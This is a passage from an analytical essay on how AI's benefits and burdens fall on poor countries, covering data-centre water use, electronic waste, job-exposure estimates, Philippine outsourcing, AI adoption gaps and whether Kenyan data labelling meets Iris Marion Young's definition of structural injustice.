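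So far, most of this burden falls outside poor countries. The agency estimated that the United States used 45 per cent of all data centre electricity in 2024, China 25 per cent and Europe 15 per cent, while low-income countries have almost no data centre capacity. People in rich countries object to data centres as well. In November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

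The American votes weaken the claim that rich countries have kept AI's benefits and sent its local burdens abroad. They also show that many Americans can refuse a data centre, whereas Pena had to go to court to learn how much water one would use. If enough American towns refuse, developers may look for sites in countries where residents have less power to object, though this is not yet a documented trend.

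### Electronic waste

AI companies replace their chips every few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated that servers running large language models produced about 2,600 tonnes of waste in 2023. They forecast a total of 1.2 million to 5 million tonnes for 2020 to 2030, depending on how widely people adopt AI. In their highest scenario, the annual amount reaches 2.5 million tonnes in 2030.

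The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* estimated that the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 and projected 82 million for 2030. AI's share would therefore grow from almost nothing to about 3 per cent in the highest scenario. Old phones, televisions, refrigerators and washing machines would still make up nearly all the rest. Wang and colleagues found that longer use, repair and recycling could cut AI's waste by 16 to 86 per cent.

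Most electronic waste stays in the country that produced it. The *Global E-waste Monitor* estimated that 5.1 million tonnes crossed a border in 2022, including about 3.3 million tonnes that went from high-income countries to middle- and low-income ones without proper controls. If the same share of AI's waste were exported this way, the amount would reach about 130,000 tonnes a year by 2030 in the highest scenario. The figure could be lower, because large companies can resell used servers or send them to specialist recyclers more easily than households can dispose of old televisions. It could be higher if used servers are exported as second-hand goods and become waste soon after they arrive.

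At the end of that route, workers burn cables to recover copper and use acid to extract gold from circuit boards. The fumes and dust contain lead and other poisons, which are especially dangerous to children and pregnant women. The World Health Organization's *Children and Digital Dumpsites* (2021) estimated that up to 12.9 million women work in the informal waste sector, which handles many kinds of waste besides electronics. Children who live nearby breathe the same smoke as the workers but get none of the money from selling the metal.

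## Does AI threaten jobs and export income in poor countries?

People who have no part in making AI may still have to compete with it. AI now competes mainly with office workers, who are a small share of the workforce in poor countries. These countries could therefore lose existing jobs as well as jobs that would otherwise have been created.

### How economists estimate exposure

Economists cannot yet observe most of AI's effects on work, so they estimate exposure, meaning how far AI could do or assist with a job's tasks. They break each occupation into tasks, score every task and combine the scores. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, produced one such index with Poland's National Research Institute. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) explains that the index's designers took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official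 classification of occupations. They then surveyed 1,640 workers, consulted experts and used AI models to judge how feasible automating each task would be.

The index uses both an occupation's average score and how much the scores vary between tasks. Suppose an invoice clerk's four tasks score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. A shop assistant's tasks score 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, because AI can write a product description but cannot restock a shelf. The clerk's average is 0.65 with little variation, so AI might automate most of her job. The assistant's average is 0.4 with wide variation, so AI is more likely to help with part of her job, which economists call augmentation. Gmyrek and colleagues cite some American evidence for this distinction, a study in which demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but increased with the variation between tasks.

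Other indices use different tests. The World Bank describes one that counts a task as exposed if a language model can do it as well as a person in less than half the time. The main indices rank occupations similarly but can give very different estimates of how many jobs are exposed. Georgieva cites an IMF estimate that about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are exposed, and about 60 per cent in advanced economies. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate about 25 per cent worldwide and 32 per cent in high-income countries.

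An exposure score does not show whether anyone will lose a job. A firm may find the software too expensive, or its customers may insist on talking to a person. Even when AI makes staff faster, employment depends on how much more work comes in. The World Bank cites a trial in which an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support staff by 15 per cent. A call centre with that gain would need 13 per cent fewer agents if it received no extra calls, but as many as before if lower prices brought in 15 per cent more calls. The scores also describe existing tasks, so they leave out any new jobs AI creates and any abilities it gains later.

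### More jobs at risk in rich countries

The World Bank (2026) estimated how many jobs generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could automate or make more productive.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

By these figures, a job in a rich country is more than three times as likely to be at risk from AI as a job in a poor one, while the potential for higher productivity is almost the same in both groups of countries. The main reason is that a smaller share of people in poor countries do office work, and chatbots cannot do manual work such as farming or bricklaying. The figures count against the simple claim that job losses from AI fall on the poor.

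The people most exposed to AI within poor countries are also relatively well off. In Senegal, Gmyrek and colleagues found that 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households had exposed jobs, compared with 6 per cent in the poorest fifth. Across 16 African and Latin American countries, all the exposed occupations with below-median incomes were at the lowest level of exposure. They included drivers, craft workers and sales staff, whom AI is more likely to assist than replace.

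Low- and middle-income countries may still have more jobs at risk than rich countries, even though a smaller share of their jobs is at risk, because most of the world's workers live there. For example, 14.2 per cent of 10 million workers in a rich country would be 1.42 million jobs, while 4.5 per cent of 40 million workers in a group of poorer countries would be 1.8 million.

Low exposure to AI can also be a symptom of poverty. A woman who grows cassava by hand is unlikely to be replaced by a chatbot, partly because her country has few office jobs. If the country creates more office jobs, its exposure will rise. Workers who lose their jobs may also suffer more in a poor country than in a rich one, because their government has less money to support or retrain them.

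### Who has the internet access to gain or lose

*Disruption without Dividend*, by researchers at the ILO and the World Bank, is the fullest global study of this question. It covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment. About 15 per cent of jobs in low-income countries are exposed to AI, compared with about 32 per cent in high-income countries. Less than 3 per cent of workers in low-income countries are in jobs at high risk of automation. The World Bank used these researchers' exposure scores in its own report, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

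The study's main addition is data on internet access. Among university graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 per cent have jobs at risk of automation, and 72 per cent of those workers are already online. Workers who might benefit from AI are often less likely to be online. Shop assistants, for example, could use it to manage stock or answer customers, but only 4.3 per cent of them in Guinea-Bissau have internet access, compared with nearly all in Poland. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may experience AI's disruption sooner than its benefits.

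Their evidence is stronger for the missing benefits than for the early losses. The surveys recorded whether workers or their households had internet access, but employers decide whether to automate. An insurance company in Dakar could buy software to process claims even if none of its clerks had a connection at home, and a clerk with a smartphone may work in a ministry that still keeps its records on paper. Internet access makes rapid job losses possible in these offices, but it does not show that they are imminent.

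Estimates of how many workers miss out on AI's benefits depend on how researchers measure access. Gmyrek and colleagues counted 441.8 million jobs that AI could assist, of which 66.9 million, or 15 per cent, belonged to people without internet access. This count leaves out China and many of the poorest countries, so the true gap is probably larger. The World Bank's earlier *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* found that gaps in digital access held back up to half of the jobs that AI could make more productive, or about 17 million. It looked at digital technology at work, where many people who own a phone have no suitable computer or software.

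Standard indices also assume that people with the same job title do the same tasks everywhere. A secretary in Warsaw may spend her day drafting documents on a computer, while one in Accra may spend much of hers carrying files and dealing with visitors. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries did less analysis and more manual or routine work, even in occupations with high exposure scores. When they adjusted for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the exposure ranking while Japan and Singapore rose.

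The standard figures therefore probably overstate both the threat and the promise of AI in poor countries. But the surveys from most of the poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only towns and cities. Many offices have bought computers since then, so the adjustment may now be too large.

### The office jobs that may never appear

In today's rich countries, clerical work helped many women enter the workforce and gave young people a first step towards better jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues fear that AI will take over clerical jobs before poorer countries have created many of them. They call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which countries start losing factory jobs at much lower incomes than earlier industrial countries did.

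Employment figures could easily miss such a loss. Suppose a farmer's daughter in Zambia would have become a bank clerk in 2035, but the bank has stopped hiring clerks by then. She has not lost a job, because she never had one. To detect the loss, economists would have to estimate how many office jobs Zambia would have created without AI.

Employment data up to 2023 show no sign of the bypass. The World Bank found that the sectors most exposed to AI had increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries over roughly the previous decade. But nearly all of those years came before ChatGPT, so the data mainly show the growth that was possible without generative AI. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services accounted for only 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019. If AI stopped such industries from expanding, a country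 could lose much more growth than their small workforces suggest.

AI might also open skilled work to more people by helping less experienced workers do what once required a specialist. The World Bank gives the example of less qualified health workers screening medical images in place of scarce specialists. This could create careers for people who cannot afford years of training, though greater competition for the jobs might hold down their pay. Researchers do not yet know which effect will be larger in the poorest countries.

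### Outsourcing in the Philippines

Some developing countries depend on office work for foreign clients. In the Philippines, people answer calls and process records for companies abroad, so the industry is an early test of whether AI will destroy such jobs. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (June 2026) reported that automation was starting to take over tasks that workers in the Philippines and India used to do.

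Philippine outsourcing has nevertheless continued to grow. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the industry had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025, and that recent figures showed employment still rising. Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) cites an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time workers in contact centres and related services, with hires up 4 per cent. The association has an interest in presenting AI as good for the industry, but it would have struggled to hide a collapse in employment.

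Job growth has begun to lag behind income growth. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) found in July that revenue from exported services was still rising while employment growth was slowing. We would expect this pattern if AI let each worker handle more business, but it could also result from weaker demand or a shift to work that earns more per employee. The slowdown alone therefore does not prove that AI is replacing people.

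The industry's targets and forecasts also suggest slower hiring. Its target for 2026 was 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion in exports (Ayeng, *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*, 2026). In July the main industry association lowered its 2028 forecasts for both revenue and jobs, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 菲律宾商报 (*IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測*, 2026). *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) gives the association's range for 2028 revenue as $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion. Even the bottom of that range is higher than revenue in 2025.

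By September the industry expected revenue of $45 billion in 2027, with AI raising efficiency but not headcount, according to 菲律宾商报's *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026). The association's outgoing head, Jack Madrid, said its strategy had shifted from adding staff to developing skills for AI and higher-value work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

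If revenue reached $45 billion while employment stayed at 1.9 million, revenue per worker would rise from about $21,000 to about $23,700. Employers could use the extra revenue to raise wages, pay for AI software, cut prices for foreign clients or increase profits. Existing staff might benefit while school leavers and graduates found fewer openings. The Straits Times identifies entry-level opportunities as the industry's main challenge.

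Call-centre staff are not typical of the global poor. The World Bank's report describes their work as tiring but decently paid. Poorer people could still suffer if these workers lost their jobs and sent less money to relatives or spent less in local shops. The country would also earn less foreign currency. These are possible effects of a future decline, as the industry's revenue is still growing.

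### Fewer job adverts and freelance contracts

Elsewhere, the clearest measured changes are in hiring. A study reported by the World Bank examined online job adverts in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, adverts for work that AI could easily replace fell substantially in high-income countries, but the fall in low- and middle-income countries was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

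Some occupations had larger falls than that average. In South Asia, where India has by far the largest outsourcing industry, generative AI reduced monthly job adverts by about 20 per cent for the white-collar occupations that it could most easily replace. The World Bank also compared hiring across nearly 200,000 firms and found that greater exposure was associated with a 1.6 per cent slowdown in hiring. The slowdown was larger in the local branches of multinational companies than in firms without foreign customers. One likely reason is that multinationals can move or automate work more easily.

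Georgieva reports a similar pattern across Asia and the Pacific. Employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 per cent, while demand for people who can use AI has risen, but she sees no apparent effect on the job market as a whole. Job adverts can fall before employment does, because firms often stop replacing departing staff before they dismiss anyone. Young applicants then lose out, even though few redundancies appear in the statistics.

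Freelancers have suffered sharper losses. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study by Betai and Chen of one of the largest online marketplaces for freelance work. Most of its clients are in rich countries, and developing countries supply the most workers. After ChatGPT's release, the number of outsourced positions fell by an average of 39 per cent and the total value of contracts by 48 per cent. A relatively small group of freelancers moved into more complex and better-paid work.

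These freelance losses are the strongest evidence so far that AI is reducing export income in developing countries, but they come from the work that is easiest to replace. A client who wants a short article translated can try a chatbot immediately, while a bank that outsources its customer service has to consider contracts, security rules and thousands of callers. Other studies that the World Bank reviewed found that AI had no measurable effect on services outsourced to developing countries, or even increased them. The freelance losses are therefore a poor guide to the whole outsourcing industry, though they may be an early sign of what larger clients will do.

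Kenya offers less evidence about automation. Sama, a data-work contractor, laid off workers there after losing a client, and nobody has shown that AI had become able to do their jobs.

### Could automation undo development based on cheap labour?

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI and related automation could reverse the income gains many developing countries had made over the previous half-century. Those countries had raised incomes by selling goods and services that they could produce with cheaper labour than rich countries.

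Their argument starts from the fact that a low wage is an advantage only over people who earn more. Suppose resolving a customer's complaint costs an American company $3 with an employee in Ohio and $1 with a contractor in Manila, so the company sends the work to Manila. If an AI system can then resolve the complaint for 50 cents, the Philippine contractor must halve its price or lose the business, even though it already charges only a third of what the work would cost in Ohio.

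Korinek and Stiglitz added that new technology could reduce the need for raw materials, which many poor countries export. Lower demand for a country's labour and resources would push down the prices of its exports. The country could then afford fewer imports, even if it produced as much as before. They also expected a few companies, most of them in rich countries, to dominate AI markets.

These losses are harder to compensate across borders. When automation enriches some Americans and puts others out of work, the United States can tax the winners to help the losers. A Filipino worker who loses her job to the same software has no claim on American tax revenue. An advance that makes the world richer could therefore leave a whole country poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz presented this as a danger that better national policies and international rules could reduce.

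The argument depends on AI replacing more labour than it assists. If AI instead made workers in poor countries much more productive, foreign clients might send them more work. Cheaper goods and services would also help consumers there. The World Trade Organization forecasts that AI could increase world trade by 34 to 37 per cent by 2040, partly by making it easier to overcome language barriers and clear customs. It is unclear from this forecast whether the poorest countries would win much of the extra trade.

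No general reversal has occurred since 2021. Philippine outsourcing has grown, and the AI boom has increased demand for some manufactured exports. The World Bank found that goods used to build and run AI made up nearly 17 per cent of world trade by the end of 2025, compared with about 13 per cent in 2023. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports by value. But the leading suppliers among them, including China and Viet Nam, already had strong manufacturing industries, so their success is little reassurance to poor countries without electronics factories. Data centres have also increased demand for minerals such as copper, so AI has not yet had the effect on raw materials that Korinek and Stiglitz feared.

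The losses among freelancers and the weaker hiring in exposed occupations fit their argument. They also affect services as an alternative route to development. In a blog post on generative AI, the World Bank observed that automation was making it harder for countries to grow through manufacturing. Services are the obvious replacement, but the industries most exposed to AI are finance, information technology and professional services. Countries that turn to services because they cannot compete with automated factories may therefore face competition from AI as well.

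Korinek and Stiglitz were writing about many kinds of automation, including factory robots, so the first few years of chatbots are only a partial test of their argument. The World Bank has modelled how much employment in low- and middle-income countries could be exposed to AI by 2035. The share is about a quarter in its moderate scenario, which assumes that 2.5 per cent of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year. It exceeds half in the advanced scenario, in which AI also becomes able to do routine manual work. AI would then begin to compete with farm labourers and factory workers, many of whom are much poorer than the office workers whose jobs it threatens today.

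## What have poor people gained from using AI?

AI competes with freelance translators, but it can also give farmers better forecasts or help clinics that have few doctors. Most people in poor countries have not yet used a chatbot, but some benefit from AI that a weather service, school or clinic uses on their behalf. Counting users therefore leaves out some of the people who benefit.

### Eighty years for steam, six months for ChatGPT

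High-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. The delay was about 40 years for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet. The World Bank contrasts these delays with the spread of ChatGPT. More than 70 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States at its launch in November 2022, but within six months half came from middle-income countries.

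AI has spread between countries faster than steam power did, but these figures measure different things. The older ones measure when lower-income countries widely adopted a technology, while the ChatGPT figure measures where its traffic came from. Most of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so those countries could supply half the traffic even if only a small share of their people used ChatGPT. The figure also leaves out the poorest countries, where the World Bank's later estimates show hardly any use.

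| Country income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

This table covers only internet users. The ITU estimates that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income countries are online in 2026. At those rates, about 23 per cent of all people in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with about 0.2 per cent in low-income countries. The ratio is therefore about 100 among all people, up from about 36 among internet users. This calculation is rough because the adoption figures and the ITU estimates come from different years.

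### Who uses AI now

Microsoft publishes more recent estimates, which cover generative AI products in general. It divides the world into a Global North and a Global South, roughly the richer and the poorer countries. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from a news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Working-age users, North | Working-age users, South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
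|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the share of people using AI has grown by about a quarter in both the North and the South. The world average of 18.8 per cent implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. About two-thirds of the world's AI users therefore live there too, even though a person in a rich country is much more likely to use AI.

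Countries within each group differ widely. In Singapore, 64.3 per cent of working-age people use generative AI. Thailand, a leading exporter of AI hardware, reached only 13.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* put some of the least developed countries below 10 per cent.

These user numbers are indirect estimates. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that Microsoft starts with anonymous records of activity on its own products in 147 economies, then adjusts them for people's access to devices and use of phones. The estimates are probably least reliable where few people own a computer. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also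 counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day.

In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that national income explains much of the difference between countries in how much people use its products. It found that a 1 per cent higher GDP per person goes with 0.7 per cent more use per person. On that pattern, people in a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much. But *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Low income therefore does not fully explain low use, and a country may be able to raise its use before it becomes much richer.

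So far, AI use has become slightly more concentrated in the countries that use it most. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 per cent. Within the United States, by contrast, use per person was becoming more even across states.

### Users within poor countries

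National figures do not show whether poor people use AI. India accounts for 5.8 per cent of all use of Claude's website and app, second only to the United States, but it has more than a sixth of the world's people. Anthropic found that use within India was concentrated and leaned towards professional work. It also reports that early adopters with valuable technical uses still dominate in poorer countries generally. This fits Fan and Nguyen's earlier finding that nearly all the value of the time AI saves in developing countries comes from a small group of professionals.

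Early users may also keep their lead. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was still about 4 points when Anthropic compared people doing similar tasks in the same country. If practice explains the difference, people who start late will get less from the same tool. But some early users who got poor results had probably stopped using Claude, and leaving them out of the data would make experienced users look more successful. Anthropic also relied on Claude's own assessment of whether a conversation had succeeded.

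Businesses show a similar pattern. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 23 per cent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 per cent in the United States, and that the gap is wider for advanced uses. It also finds that firms were more likely to adopt AI if they were already productive, innovative and connected to markets. Its survey of AI adoption covered only registered firms with at least five workers in manufacturing, construction and services, so it excluded farms and roadside stalls, where many of the poorest people earn their living.

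### Weather forecasts for farmers in Telangana

Many of the clearest gains come from systems that are older and simpler than chatbots. The World Bank attributes most of the visible improvements in public services to predictive AI, which forecasts events or assigns scores. A farmer can act on such a forecast without owning a smartphone or knowing that AI produced it.

Smallholders in the Indian state of Telangana changed their plans in response to AI weather forecasts. Some raised their spending on the farm by as much as a third, while others made net savings of up to $560 each, according to the World Bank.

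These opposite reactions can both be improvements. A farmer has to buy seed and fertiliser before she knows what the weather will do. If she always prepares for a bad season, she loses income in the good ones, and if she always prepares for a good season, a drought can leave her in debt. A reliable forecast lets her spend more when the crop is likely to succeed and less when it is likely to fail. Once somebody has paid to produce the forecast, sending it to one more farmer costs little.

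The reported amounts are maximums, though, so they do not show what a typical farmer gained. Higher spending also does not guarantee higher income, because the extra fertiliser pays off only if the harvest is good enough. Results from a single season can overstate or understate the benefit, and a forecast that is right in most years will still be wrong in some. A farmer with savings can survive one expensive mistake more easily than a farmer who borrowed to buy seed.

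Smallholders are often poor, but they have land to farm. Telangana's landless labourers cannot plant more when the forecast is good, and they may even lose days of paid work if a bad forecast leads landowners to plant less. This possible side effect has not been measured, and a study that interviewed only farmers would miss it.

### Schools, clinics and courts

The World Bank reports that several countries have recorded meaningful improvements in learning from AI tutoring. AI can also help teachers plan lessons, prepare exercises at each pupil's level and comment on work more quickly. These uses matter most where a teacher has too many pupils to give each one much attention.

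AI tutors may find it hardest to help the pupils who are furthest behind. Nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text, so a tutor that communicates in writing is of little use to them. Nearly a third of the region's rural schools lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack a reliable internet connection. A trial in schools with electricity and internet can show that the software works, but its results would not apply to village schools without them.

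Pupils who use AI may also learn less. The World Bank sees early signs that students are letting AI do some of their thinking. A chatbot may help a pupil hand in better essays without making the pupil a better writer. To find out whether a gain lasts, researchers have to test pupils without AI some time after the lessons end.

AI that helps less specialised staff to screen medical images could be most useful in low- and lower-middle-income countries, where the shortage of radiologists is worst. But a correct diagnosis improves a patient's health only if she can then get treatment, and according to the World Bank, just 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Bank concludes that few AI health tools have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use.

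A failure in Nigeria shows why trials in rich countries are not enough. An AI tool trained on data from high-income countries consistently recommended far too many laboratory tests, because it had learned medical norms that suited those countries better than Nigeria. Patients who pay for their own tests could have ended up worse off, even if every result was accurate.

Kenya's judiciary uses AI to help assign more than 10,000 cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators, which has reduced a large backlog. People waiting for a decision about land or unpaid wages could benefit without using the software themselves, but those who cannot afford to bring a case gain nothing directly.

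AI has been less successful at finding the people who most need help. Governments want to use mobile phone data to identify poor households because household surveys are slow and expensive. The World Bank examined the method's shortcomings in Bangladesh and concluded that it was not yet a solution. A system that is right on average may still do serious harm, because an error can deprive a poor family of assistance.

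The World Bank is optimistic about AI, but it acknowledges that despite thousands of applications and pilot projects, definitive evidence that AI is speeding up growth, creating better jobs or improving services at scale "is hard to find". Poor people have gained from particular projects, but it remains unclear how many have gained or by how much.

### The case for "small AI"

The World Bank's main proposal for spreading these gains is "small AI", its term for low-cost tools, usually built for one task, that work where electricity, computing power and internet access are limited. The World Bank argues that these tools can deliver scarce expertise by text message or voice call, even to people with basic phones.

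Some countries have too few doctors or agricultural advisers and may need a generation to train enough. The argument is that AI could supply some of these experts' knowledge much sooner, without the country having to spend billions of dollars building a leading model. Developers can download a model that a foreign company has released, adapt it to local laws, languages and habits, and build a simple service on it. Southeast Asia's SEA-LION and Latin America's Latam-GPT are regional adaptations. A few developers have instead built their own local-language models, such as InkubaLM in Sub-Saharan Africa.

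Voice services that work on basic phones avoid some of the obstacles that keep poor people from using ordinary chatbots. They can help people who cannot read, and a basic phone costs less than a smartphone. But many people in low-income countries own no mobile phone at all. Some can borrow one, though a woman who has to ask her husband for his phone may not want to use it for a question about her health.

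Small AI still depends on what the World Bank calls complements, the things a tool needs before it is useful. The first are electricity and connectivity. Microsoft estimated in 2025 that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI. About 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa remain offline. According to the World Bank, the region has 18 per cent of the world's population but 0.6 per cent of its data centre capacity, and only 5 per cent of the region's data centres are ready for AI. Tools that run on a phone or on computers abroad don't need local data centres, but their users still need electricity to charge their devices.

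Language is a separate obstacle. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after accounting for income and internet access. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes part of the recent rise in use across Asia to better performance in Asian languages. These findings don't prove that better language support would have the same effect in Malawi, but they suggest that some people don't use AI tools because the tools work poorly in their languages.

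Skills and institutions determine whether an AI's answer helps anyone. A health worker has to recognise bad advice, and a clinic needs medicine to prescribe. Kenya's case-assignment system would have achieved little without 1,500 mediators to take the cases. Low-income countries have the greatest need but are the least prepared. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

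These requirements weaken the claim that AI lets poor countries skip slow and expensive stages of development. If a village first needs power lines, schools and a staffed clinic, much of the benefit will come from those investments, which would have been worth making without AI. The World Bank replies that AI makes them more valuable. A nurse with an internet connection and a good diagnostic tool can do more than one with only the connection. This is plausible, but a government with little money still has to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on software or on more nurses.

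### Keeping a useful service running

A successful trial also doesn't settle who will pay for the service afterwards. AI tools need continuing maintenance, partly because of model drift, which means they become less accurate as conditions move away from those in their training data. For example, a pest-advice tool trained on past seasons may give worse advice as the climate changes. The World Bank therefore urges governments to treat AI as a permanent running cost and to keep checking how well it performs. If a donor pays for the first two years and nobody takes over, farmers may lose a service they have come to rely on.

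Low prices could also be temporary. Advanced language models have become much cheaper to use, and developers can still adapt many models for free. But the World Bank found that the share of notable new models that companies release openly has fallen steadily since 2020. A clinic that has already downloaded a model can keep using it, but a cheap service that rents a foreign company's model may have to raise its price or close if the company changes its terms.

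## Do the facts meet Young's definition of structural injustice?

Some smallholders in India have saved money by using AI weather forecasts, while some data workers in Kenya say that labelling disturbing material made them ill. Facts like these do not settle whether the distribution of AI's benefits and burdens is a structural injustice in Young's sense. Her definition fits the situations of only some of the people AI affects.

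### Turning the definition into five tests

Applying Young's definition to a process means asking four questions: whether it affects a large category of people, whether they face a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, whether the threat arises from many agents acting within accepted rules, and whether the same processes enable others. A fifth question is whether people could arrange their institutions differently. The definition doesn't state it, but it follows from Young's contrast between injustice and bad luck, because a threat that no human arrangement could remove is a misfortune.

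To meet the fourth question's requirement, someone has to identify a process that produces both the benefit and the burden. A common kind of argument shows only that the two exist side by side, which does not meet the definition. For example, a student in Boston may have an AI tutor while a boy in Congo digs cobalt by hand. The contrast is painful, but most of that cobalt goes into batteries that have nothing to do with the tutor.

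Young's account of such connections draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued that people owe justice to everyone whose activity they take for granted in their own plans. A company that trains a chatbot counts on somebody to label the data, even if it never learns the person's name, but it doesn't count on anything from a farmer who has never been online.

Three invented people show how much the answers vary. One labels images in Nairobi on a short contract. Another answered calls in Manila until her employer's client replaced her with software. The third grows maize in Malawi and has no internet access.

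| Test | Data worker | Call-centre worker | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it affect a large category of people? | Probably, though nobody has counted them | Potentially, in an industry of about 1.9 million | Yes, she is one of about 2 billion people offline |
| Do they face a systematic threat? | Yes, of domination | Only if they have little to fall back on | Yes, of deprivation |
| Does it arise from many agents within accepted rules? | Mostly | Yes | Probably, but most of them have nothing to do with AI |
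| Do the same processes enable others? | Yes | Yes | Nobody has shown this for AI |
| Could institutions be arranged otherwise? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The data worker in Nairobi

Young set no minimum size for a category of people, so her definition can still apply to data workers without a reliable count of them. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* identified 17 data-labour firms, ten of which operated in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries. Some firms describe this work only as "call centre services" and give moderators the title of customer service representative, so official statistics could miss many of these workers.

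The evidence of domination is strong. The same researchers surveyed 81 current and former data workers, nearly all of them in Kenya. Of the 63 who described their difficulties, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. Almost a quarter of those who gave the length of their contracts had contracts of less than three months. This threat is systematic because it comes from the contract, not just from a bad manager. Anyone who needs a renewal every few months has a reason to keep quiet. The figures may be lower among data workers in general, since a union distributed the questionnaire and most respondents had already lost their jobs.

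Someone can have power over others without dominating them. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, criticises McKeown for assuming that power and domination go together. If a client had to give notice and negotiate with a union before ending a contract, it would still have power over the workers, but they would have a say in how it used that power. Fairwork found no recognised independent body of this kind at Sama, so the word "domination" fits.

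The case for deprivation is weaker, because many data workers earn more than a labourer on the minimum wage. But Young was concerned with people's chances to use their abilities as well as with their income. McKeown, in *Sweatshop Labour as Global Structural Exploitation*, borrows the political theorist C. B. Macpherson's idea that long hours of tedious work use up the energy people need for their own projects. That could describe a psychology graduate who outlines pedestrians all day, but it could also describe many bored graduates in London. It would therefore be unwise to rest the verdict on deprivation, and Young's definition doesn't require it, because domination is enough.

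Most of the people involved follow accepted rules. Clients look for a good price, contractors compete for their business, the government wants jobs and graduates apply for them. McKeown discusses the philosopher Robert Mayer's view that companies in competitive markets must "exploit or fail". This may be true of a contractor that could lose its only large client. McKeown replies that companies at the top of a supply chain have more freedom, since they can choose suppliers with better conditions.

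Some of the conduct may break the rules. In the African survey, 38 of 62 workers said they worked more than eight hours a day, the standard in national labour law. Kenyan courts have yet to decide the claims of forced labour. If a court upholds them, it will have found ordinary wrongs with identifiable culprits. But a contractor that obeyed every law could still hire people for three months at a time and leave them afraid to complain.

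The link between the data workers' burden and other people's gain is unusually clear. Suppose a client needs a labeller for nine months of the year. At Sama's lowest salary, about $238 a month, paying her through the three quiet months would cost $714. If the contractor instead puts her "on the bench" without pay, she loses that money, a quarter of a full year's pay. The client can expand and shrink its workforce cheaply because the workers cannot count on next month's wages. The same contract term benefits the client and threatens the worker, which is the main reason the data worker fits Young's definition best.

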